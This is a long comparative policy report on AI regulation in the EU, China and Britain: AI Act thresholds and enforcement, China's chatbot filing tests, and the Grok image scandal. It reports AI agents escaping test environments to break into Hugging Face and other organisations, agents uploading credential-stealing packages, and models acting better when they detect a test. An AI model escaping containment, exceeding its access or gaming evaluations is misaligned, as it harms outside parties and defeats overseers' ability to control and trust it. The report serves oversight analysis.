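Members of Congress have introduced bills including the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, which contains an emergency power. Rasser's timetable depends on testers who already know the model well, because 72 hours is enough to check a particular claim against earlier results but not to evaluate a frontier model from scratch. He therefore pairs the emergency power with a compulsory 30-day review before release. That would be an overt licensing system of the kind that Executive Order 14409 disclaims, and CAISI's 30 or so staff could not run it. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimates that a properly equipped CAISI would need about $84 million a year.

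## The EU AI Act: delegated acts, the code of practice and expert alerts

The US Commerce Secretary used export law to stop Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, though Congress had not written that law with chatbots in mind. The EU has a law for this purpose, the AI Act, which lets the European Commission restrict a general-purpose AI model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Act also puts extra duties on the providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. A provider is the company that develops a model and places it on the market. Article 55 requires providers to test these models, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office.

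A finding can change a provider's duties by three routes, which differ in legal force. A delegated act can change which models carry the Article 55 duties, and it binds every provider. A revision of the code of practice can change the recommended way of meeting those duties, but providers sign the code voluntarily. In a case against one provider, the Commission can demand information, evaluate the model and require changes, and it can fine the provider if it refuses.

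### The compute threshold

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Engineers commonly estimate the figure for a language model like this:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Twice as much text would put it well over. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will.

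A provider may rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in an annex to the Act such as benchmark results and the number of business users. A designated provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment. The Commission therefore doesn't need a new threshold to deal with one unusually dangerous small model, but an outdated threshold is a bigger problem when it misclassifies many models.

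Legislators agreed on the 10^25 compute threshold in December 2023, when only a handful of models exceeded it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, had identified more than 30 by June 2025. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Models above the threshold are hard to count exactly because many developers no longer disclose how much computation they use.

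It isn't obvious whether the compute threshold should be raised or lowered. Raising it would free older and weaker models from the extra duties and let a small AI Office concentrate on the strongest ones. But a model that could help an attacker in 2023 doesn't become harmless because better models exist. Lowering the threshold would catch models that reach high capabilities with less computation, but also many ordinary ones. It may be better to add measures of capability, which the Act allows.

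Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators used alongside it. The Commission consults experts from the member states and normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. After it adopts the act, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object under Article 97, and either can extend the period by another three. They can block the act but not amend it. The act can take effect sooner if both say early that they won't object. Otherwise, the comment and objection periods take about four to seven months, long enough for one to three new models at the pace of Anthropic's and OpenAI's recent releases.

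This is much faster than new legislation, so the procedure is not the main obstacle. The delay that Bertuzzi described came before the procedure began, because the Act lets the Commission judge when an update is necessary and sets no deadline for deciding. A preset trigger of the kind Schrepel proposes could help. For example, a review might begin automatically once 20 models exceed the threshold. The Commission would then have to give a reasoned answer, even if it left the threshold unchanged.

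A delegated act can bring a model under Article 55, and related powers let the Commission amend the lists of documents that providers must keep. But even a prompt delegated act cannot add a new duty to Article 55. If researchers showed that a standard safety test was worthless, moving the threshold would change only how many companies had to test their models. The code of practice contains most of the detail about testing.

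### The code of practice

Independent experts drafted the code of practice between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups. Under its safety chapter, signatories should write a framework for managing systemic risk, evaluate their models against it and give the AI Office a report on each model. According to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta did not.

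Signing the code of practice is optional, but providers must comply with the Act either way. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance until an official technical standard replaces it, while other providers must show that their own methods are adequate. According to Christoph, the Commission promises signatories "increased trust" in its guidelines and warns other providers to expect more requests for information. This gives providers a reason to sign, although a court would still judge them by the Act rather than the code.

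Under Article 56, the AI Office is to encourage and facilitate revisions of the code as appropriate, particularly as standards emerge, but there is no deadline. The first version took about ten months to write, and a narrow revision could presumably go faster. A provider that dislikes the new text can decline to sign it, so the experts revising the code have to consider how much the companies will accept. The Commission has some leverage because the Act lets it impose common rules if the AI Office judges a code inadequate.

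The Commission can sometimes change what it expects of signatories without changing the code's text. The code calls for "purposive interpretation", which means reading each commitment in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. If researchers found that a model behaves better when it detects a test, the AI Office could argue that an evaluation that ignores this effect no longer meets the existing commitment.

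In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a detailed interpretation of the code's commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Providers must assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The report draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities and a checklist. It is not binding, but a signatory whose arrangements look very different from those it describes can expect questions.

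The AI Office is now gathering views on a newer practice called embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's models, staff and documents for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a workshop on the practice in January 2027. The questions include whether evaluators should see models that the company uses only internally, and on what grounds a company may delay or redact their reports. The answers could influence what the AI Office accepts as a proper external evaluation well before anyone amends the code. Such guidance can respond to findings quickly, but neither the Parliament nor the Council gets a chance to object.

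### A case against one provider

Suppose a university team finds a reliable way to make a model on the EU market guide a novice through sabotaging a water treatment plant. The team cannot compel the Commission to act. Under the Act, only companies that build products on the model have a formal right to complain about its provider. The Commission opened a channel for these complaints in July, described in its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). People who work with a provider can use a separate whistleblower tool. An outside team would probably do best to approach the scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office.

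Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. "Reason to suspect" is a fairly low standard of evidence, which suits a body that may have only an outsider's view of the model. After an alert, the Commission may use its investigative powers once it has informed the board of member-state representatives, but the alert doesn't oblige the Commission or the provider to act.

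The AI Office would usually start by requesting information. Under Article 91, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, the information it needs and the deadline, according to the official summary in the European Commission's *Article 91*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information* notes that the panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information. In our example, the AI Office might ask for the provider's own test results on attacks against infrastructure and any earlier reports of the technique.

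If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk after an alert, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for these evaluations. The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026 and adopted the final version on 20 July, and the rules entered into force on 10 August. The Commission can demand access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to the level of access the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would reveal how the evaluators are testing the model. To save time, it can choose evaluators from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel.

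If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to require the provider to reduce that risk. Here that might mean retraining the model to refuse the sabotage requests. The Commission can also restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. The Act describes these measures as "requests", but a provider that refuses one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum fine applies if a provider refuses to give the Commission information or access. A provider can instead offer its own commitments. The Commission can make these binding, and the matter ends if the provider keeps them.

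These are the time limits that the Act, the procedural regulation and the EU treaties set along the way:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The panel sends an alert | None |
| The Commission responds to the alert | None in the Act |
| The provider answers a request for information | The Commission decides in each request |
| The provider gives access to its model | Without undue delay, and by a date in the Commission's decision |
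| The Commission completes its evaluation | None |
| The provider carries out required measures | The Commission decides in each case |
| The provider answers preliminary findings before a fine | At least 21 days |
| Its outside lawyers and experts request further documents from the file | One week after they gain access |
| A company objects to disclosure of material it calls confidential | One week |
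| The Commission imposes a fine | Five years from the conduct; each investigative step restarts the period, usually up to a limit of ten years |
| The Commission collects the fine | Five years after the decision becomes final |
| The provider challenges a decision in court | Two months |

The Commission can extend the time limits it sets if a provider gives good reasons before they expire. Most of the fixed periods protect companies during the fining stage, and hardly any require the Commission to act quickly. If it allowed two weeks for answers, two for access, six for the evaluation and two for the remedy, the sabotage case would take 12 weeks from the first request. That would be quick for an EU investigation, but longer than the average of 76 days between recent model releases.

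The procedural regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests. The Commission must also find that the provider has broken the Act, but this finding need only be prima facie, meaning that it looks well founded before a full investigation. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, by contrast, alleged no violation.

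The legal basis for interim measures may be weak. The AI Act's provisions on model providers do not mention them, so a company could argue that the Commission created a power that only the legislature could grant. The Commission would probably reply that its power to withdraw a model would be of little use if it couldn't act in time. No court has considered the question.

Uuk (2026) commented on the March draft in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. He welcomed the interim measures but called it arbitrary to limit them to the period before proceedings open. An investigation of a complex model may take a long time, and the danger may become clear only partway through. He also asked the Commission to confirm that the measures cover models already on sale. The final text makes neither change.

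Uuk had more success with the rules on evaluators. The final version requires them to declare conflicts of interest, which the draft didn't, and lets the Commission dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt. The Commission still has to check only the last 12 months of an expert's contracts with providers. The EU's medicines agency looks back three years at employment in the industry, and its food safety agency looks back five years at a wider range of interests. A short period is defensible while few people know how to test frontier models and many of those who do have worked for the companies that build them.

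He also asked that the Commission publish a summary of each evaluation, but the final rules do not require this. Without a summary, a developer may never learn that its own model has a flaw the Commission found in a rival's. The public would also find it hard to tell whether the Commission dropped a case because the model was safe or for some other reason.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office depended on cooperation until the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). In March, an official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The Next Web reported that the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June. The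 AI Office still prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, but the law firm WSGR notes that it may use its formal powers if the dialogues do not resolve its concerns.

Two sets of incidents tested this approach almost at once. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July.

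On 1 September the Commission said it had sent requests for information, mostly about safety and copyright, to more than 30 companies. It did not name the companies (AFP, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). Ten days later its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

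On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. The AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The European Commission confirmed the requests on 25 November in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It had asked about every case in which a model breached containment, whether any affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. The scientific panel contributed questions. The announcement doesn't mention a qualified alert or the designation of a model.

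Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic and could open formal proceedings in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

More than four months after the July disclosures, the Commission had announced no binding order to change a model or a company's safeguards. The US government, by contrast, restricted Fable 5 about a day after receiving the Amazon finding. The US case was more urgent, because Fable 5 was on public sale when researchers broke its safeguards, while the EU is investigating what happened in tests that the companies had disclosed. The Commission was also using new powers and working with a panel appointed only in June. Its slower approach gives both companies a chance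 to answer in writing before it decides anything. But its strong formal powers did little to shorten the inquiry, and OpenAI and Anthropic each released new models while it was asking questions.

### Serious incidents and dangers found inside a laboratory

The Commission learned of the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI told it. Whether the company had to is less clear. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Act defines a serious incident by its results. It must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

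- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this definition fits models badly. Legislators wrote it for finished AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the chapter on general-purpose models. Of the four results, only harm to property plausibly covers the attack on Hugging Face, and in this context "property" appears to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, a model could break out of its test environment and attack another company without the attack counting as a serious incident.

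The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that read the reporting duty as covering serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, such as cyberattacks or a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. The code goes further and explicitly includes breaches in which the model was directly or indirectly involved. Signatories promise a first report within two days of learning of a model's role in a critical infrastructure disruption, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Neither document binds a court, although LawAI considers the Commission's reading persuasive because it serves the purpose of the reporting duty.

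Another difficulty is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The main part in the Hugging Face attack was played by IM1, an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement could bring the whole incident under the Act, including what IM1 did, because a report that left out the main attacker would be useless. That argument depends on the involvement of a released model, so OpenAI would have had a stronger case for not reporting the incident if IM1 had acted alone.

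OpenAI's report is therefore weak evidence that the duty works, and another incident suggests that it may not. In May 2026, OpenAI agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public software repository, and some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI says OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. The company may have believed in good faith that the law did not require it to.

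The duty may also not cover a near miss, such as staff stopping a model just before it escapes, or a laboratory test showing that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The code closes part of this gap by requiring signatories to describe their evaluations in the report they submit when they release a model. But that helps little if the company keeps the model in-house for months or never releases it.

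LawAI wants the AI Office to confirm that attacks by a model count as serious incidents, and to include near misses that reveal a material increase in risk. It also wants reporting to cover internal models whose actions have a substantial effect in the EU, though it concedes that the Act may not support such a broad reading. Companies might object that they would have to report every odd result, even from tests designed to provoke unusual behaviour. Requiring a material increase in risk partly addresses this concern, but companies would still decide what is material. LawAI also suggests rewarding openness, for instance by treating a provider that reports all its incidents as acting in good faith.

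### Missing standards and the postponed high-risk rules

The Act's rules on high-risk uses show what can happen when technical detail arrives late. They cover systems that sort job applications, score exams or assess creditworthiness, among others. The requirements are broad, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. European standards bodies were supposed to turn such phrases into test methods and documents. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law.

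The Commission asked the standards bodies in 2023 to finish this work by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most uses and a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices. Companies might have had to prove compliance without an agreed method, and the organisations that certify some of these products would have had no common standard for assessing them.

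In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act. As Christoph describes, the high-risk duties would have started once standards and other support were ready, or on set dates at the latest. The final law instead postponed the main duties to fixed dates, 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. This gave companies certainty, but the duties will begin on those dates even if the standards are late again, unless legislators postpone the duties a second time.

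The Commission could have avoided the delay by writing common specifications itself, which the Act allows when standards bodies fail to deliver, though doing this well would have required time and engineers. For general-purpose models, legislators had provided the code of practice as a temporary substitute for standards, so the model duties could start on schedule, and the Omnibus did not change those duties. A similar substitute for the high-risk rules would have been harder to write because they cover products as different as recruitment software and surgical robots.

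The Omnibus also shows how quickly the EU can amend the AI Act now that it is in force. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June 2026, about seven months after the Commission's proposal, and the changes became law in time for the August deadline. Legislators also used the amendment to ban AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. They had an unusually strong reason to hurry, because the original duties would have begun automatically if they had done nothing, and a finding about a dangerous model creates no such deadline.

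## China's tests and registration for generative AI services

Chinese regulators began enforcing their rules on generative AI in August 2023, about six months before they published the test methods. In the EU, by contrast, legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties because the standards were late. A company in China has to test a chatbot for forbidden content and satisfy the internet regulator before opening it to the public, so a bad result can delay a launch without a new rule. But the tests mostly cover what a model says about politics, social groups and individuals, and don't measure whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network.

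### The interim measures of 2023

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, published draft measures for generative AI services on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out. Comments closed on 10 May, and the CAC adopted the measures at a meeting on 23 May. The final text, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect on 15 August, 126 days after the draft was published. Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, contrast this pace with that of laws passed by the National People's Congress, which can take several years.

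The month of comments still changed the rules. The draft also covered services not offered to the public, and it required providers to retrain a model within three months of discovering unlawful content. The final text covers only services offered to the public in mainland China. According to PwC's *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the final text also dropped the draft's fines and its power to terminate a service, although penalties under other laws remain possible.

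Chinese agencies put "interim" in a title when they are trying out an approach before settling on more permanent or higher-level rules. The word doesn't weaken a measure's legal force or set an end date. The 2023 text has no expiry date, and the CAC was still applying it in November 2026. Zou and Zhang warn that making rules this way can produce a patchwork of overlapping rules. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a general AI law on its legislative plan in June 2023, but more than three years later China still has none.

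### From the provider's tests to a filing number

Article 17 of the measures applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase the text does not define. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024 and reports that officials apply the phrase to all typical public chatbots and image generators, and perhaps to some products meant only for businesses.

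Companies that offer their own model go through a procedure called filing. If an application just calls a model that someone else has already filed, its provider needs only a lighter procedure, called registration, with the local CAC office. Changing a model's weights, for example through further training, is likely to require full filing, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide by AppInChina, a company that helps foreign firms enter the Chinese market.

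Before filing, the provider collects test questions, runs them on its model or pays an outside firm to do so, and writes a report. If it does the work in-house, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legality must sign the report. The provider submits the report with its user agreement, its rules for annotating training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.

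The provider also gives officials accounts to try the model before launch. The CAC has not published the questions they ask it. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content is the main concern, and some said the CAC hands the testing to outside agencies. Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, describes two rounds of review, involving the provincial office and the national CAC.

A company cannot formally fail. If officials are dissatisfied with its model's answers, the company retrains the model and tries again, and some companies may repeat this for a long time. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate. The news outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 models, of which about 45% had completed the process. Bit Wise points out that 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have planned a public launch.

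A provider that registers successfully receives a filing number and must display it to users. If the provider later discovers illegal output, it must stop the output, retrain the model and report to the authorities. Officials can inspect the service and order corrections. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

Scholars disagree about whether this is a licensing system. Bit Wise quotes the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote that many companies merely had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, concluded that officials had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The legal text supports Zhang's reading, because Article 17 refers to an older procedure for recommendation algorithms under which a company can file up to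 ten working days after launch.

Practice is closer to Sheehan's description, at least for public chatbots. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) also classify the Chinese system as pre-market approval in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*. One of the lawyers explained the mismatch to Bit Wise: "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

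### The pass marks

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, opened a draft of the test requirements for comment on 11 October 2023 and closed the consultation two weeks later, according to Digital Policy Alert. It released the final document, TC260-003, on 29 February 2024. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) became the basis for a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. This is the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The main figures are the same in both:

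| Test | Minimum material | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | Bank of 2,000 questions, sample of 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | Bank of 500, sample of 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | Bank of 500, sample of 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data checked by people | Sample of 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
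| Training data checked by software | Sample of 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

Eight of the 31 risks concern content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert state power, pornography and the promotion of terrorism. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing copyright, and seven are violations of individual rights such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

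The provider writes the questions itself. It needs at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others, and it should update the question bank monthly. The questions the model should answer cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a provider cannot pass by making the model refuse to discuss politics. The 90% mark applies to the model's output before keyword filters and other safeguards remove anything.

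Suppose a company tests a new chatbot on 1,000 questions from the main bank, and it passes because 930 of the answers (93%) contain none of the listed risks. It also refuses 93% of the 300 questions it should refuse, but it fails this test because it refused 279 and needed to refuse 285. It passes the test on 300 ordinary questions because it refuses 12, within the limit of 15. The 2025 standard requires a model to meet every expected result, so the company must record the model's output as non-compliant.

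The company then trains the chatbot to be more cautious. It now refuses 288 of the forbidden questions (96%), enough to pass the test it failed before, but it also refuses 18 of the ordinary ones (6%), too many for the test it had passed. To pass both, the chatbot has to get better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

A chatbot can also pass by luck. One that refuses 93% of forbidden questions in the long run still has roughly a one-in-ten chance of refusing at least 285 in a random sample of 300. The 2024 document does not limit how many samples a provider may draw, so the provider could keep drawing until one passed. The officials' own tests are the main protection against this.

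The marks are also not absolute. GB/T 45654-2025 is formally a recommended standard, and the refusal rates are in an appendix "for reference". Under the 2024 document, a provider that misses a requirement can show that another measure works equally well, or describe how it plans to meet the requirement later. Officials then decide whether to accept the explanation.

### Filings so far and newer rules

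Providers had completed filing for 1,245 services and registration for 955 applications by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), its regular notice of successful filings. In August 2024, the number of filed services was 190. New filings rose from 48 in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), to 133 in September and October. Registrations are growing even faster, rising 60% in the four months after 30 June from the 598 given in AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*.

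Tech Jack Solutions estimates that filing takes three to six months and registration two to three. Even three months is longer than the average of 76 days between recent releases by Anthropic and OpenAI, so the procedure would be too slow if every new version needed a new filing. Under the national standard, providers are instead supposed to reassess a model in-house after an important upgrade. The CAC's latest notice mentions only one change to an existing filing in two months, which suggests but doesn't prove that companies handle most upgrades without going back to the regulator.

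China has added separate rules as new uses appeared. Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The CAC had published the draft in September 2024, so these rules took almost a year, far longer than the interim measures. In December 2025 the CAC proposed rules for human-like companions. The draft required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a person take over the conversation when a user talks about suicide. In its latest notice, the CAC mentions such services separately, and one of the 133 new filings was for one.

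The Cybersecurity Law, as amended in October 2025, directs the state to strengthen AI risk monitoring and assessment. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on the safety of AI agents, reports that China is also developing rules for these systems, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In sensitive sectors, regulators would decide where companies may use agents and could require filing, testing and product recalls.

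On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency announced plans for safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. The existing standard, GB/T 45654-2025, already covers the stages from collecting training data to monitoring a service after launch. The new standards would therefore add most if they required tests for dangers it leaves out.

### Why the system is fast and what the speed costs

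The CAC's mandate is so broad that the agency rarely needs new powers. If users find a phrase that gets past a chatbot's political filters, the provider can add it to the keyword list, which it should update weekly, and officials can try the phrase on the next model they review. TC260 can change the pass marks without an amendment to the interim measures. Its 2024 document took 141 days from draft to release.

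Companies also have few ways to slow the process down. The measures set no deadline for the CAC's decision, don't require it to give reasons, and provide no appeal. General Chinese law allows companies to challenge official decisions, but a company told only to keep improving its model has no refusal to challenge. Zou and Zhang find a similar gap for users, because the measures don't specify how to appeal if a provider wrongly cuts off their access.

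The lack of formal procedure makes the system hard to predict. The lawyers told Bit Wise that requirements changed within months and differed between companies. One lawyer said the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and might reserve the full procedure for high-risk models. In August 2024 the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline filing and reduce companies' costs. Bit Wise suggests that some developers may respond to the burden by selling to businesses or launching abroad first.

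Publishing the marks also gives companies a target to train towards. TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, describes agencies that prepare chatbots for the test much as tutors prepare students. China is less secretive about its test than the US government is about its classified cyber benchmark, but it publishes only the marks, not the officials' own questions.

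Some of those running or shaping the system also benefit when models pass. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offers companies up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 national standard. In its introduction to the English translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology questions whether officials can enforce the stricter parts amid "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration". The public cannot easily check whether they do, because the CAC discloses only basic information about each service.

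### Political content and dangerous capability

China's tests judge a model's answers to questions. A test of dangerous capability measures the most that a determined user could get from the model, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon obtained through jailbreaks. A chatbot can pass all of China's tests and still be dangerous in this sense. If it refuses 95% of 300 forbidden questions, it still answers 15, and an attacker may need only one answer.

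TC260's 2024 document did tell providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons. It set no test or pass mark for these dangers, and the requirements in the 2025 standard omit the passage. One of the 31 risks covers any other content that the law prohibits, so a provider could include questions about weapons in its bank, but neither document requires it to.

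Most foreign criticism concerns the political tests. Keegan's *Chinese AI chatbots reportedly must answer 2,000 questions, prove censorship compliance* gives the Tiananmen Square massacre and human rights violations as examples of topics that models must refuse to discuss. Reporters Without Borders (RSF) put sensitive questions in Chinese to DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen, and concluded in *Controlling information in the age of AI* that state propaganda and censorship are "baked into" Chinese chatbots. If so, the tests have done what they were designed to do. This is evidence that a pre-launch test can change how a whole industry trains its models, but not that the models are safe in other respects.

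Zou and Zhang defend one of the measures' stricter features, which makes AI companies responsible as producers of the content their models generate. They argue that training directly affects a model's output. They also quote the Chinese legal scholar Liming Wang, who considers falling behind technologically the greatest danger for China. This concern helps explain why the final measures were milder than the draft.

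*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that the filing system's pre-launch assessments, continuous monitoring and rapid response could be extended to more severe threats. For risks that could be widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance. It also recommends that operators be able to take over, roll back or shut down a system. Zeng Yi of Renmin University of China and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-led the group behind the report. Contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent took part, but the report does not represent their companies' positions.

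The CAC could probably adopt much of this without a new law. Article 17 already requires a security assessment, and TC260 could add a capability test to its technical requirements within months. Officials would need testers with very different skills from the people who check political answers. The test would also miss models used only inside a company, because Article 2 exempts models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. The EU's AI Act has the same gap.

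## The Grok image scandal and the laws it produced in Britain and the EU

Chinese officials test public chatbots before launch. Britain and the EU had no such check in December 2025, when users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which Elon Musk owns along with X. It produced sexualised pictures of real women and children without their consent and posted them publicly. Britain brought a new criminal offence into force about a month later, and both Britain and the EU later passed new laws. By early December 2026, neither Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, nor the European Commission had announced a decision on whether X had broken the laws that already existed.

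### The scale of the abuse

In August 2025, xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for making adult images on its website, Grok.com. On X, anyone could also address Grok in a public post and get a public answer. During December, more and more users replied to other people's photographs with requests to Grok such as "put her in a bikini".

The fullest measurements come from *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) by AI Forensics, a European non-profit. It collected 50,000 posts asking Grok for images and 20,000 of the images Grok produced on X between 25 December and 1 January, without selecting for any kind of content. About 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people were women. About 2% of the images showed someone who appeared to be under 18, though not always in minimal attire, and some of these children appeared to be under five. Nearly all the requests (95%) were replies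 to someone else's post.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample. It can't be compared directly with the 2%, because AI Forensics counted every picture of an apparent child, regardless of clothing.

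Grok produced the images from simple requests, without a jailbreak, so there was no argument about test conditions like the one that followed the Amazon finding on Fable 5.

X limited image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January. AI Forensics objected that this made money from the capability instead of removing it. On 13 and 14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal attire was down to less than 10%. On 15 January, X said it had stopped Grok's account from making intimate images of people. But xAI's separate image tool, Grok Imagine, was producing far more explicit material, and users could still make sexualised images of individuals with Grok on 20 January.

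AI Forensics published its first analysis on 5 January, which is a reasonable date to start counting from. Some people knew of the abuse earlier, since on 28 December Grok's account had posted an "apology" for sexualised images of two girls.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after 5 January |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok | 12 January | 7 |
| Ofcom opens its investigation | 12 January | 7 |
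| X announces its own restrictions | 15 January | 10 |
| Britain's offence of creating intimate images takes effect | 6 February | 32 |
| The Crime and Policing Act becomes law | 29 April | 114 |
| The EU ban becomes law | 8 July | 184 |
| The EU ban starts to apply | 2 December | 331 |

### A British offence waiting for a start date

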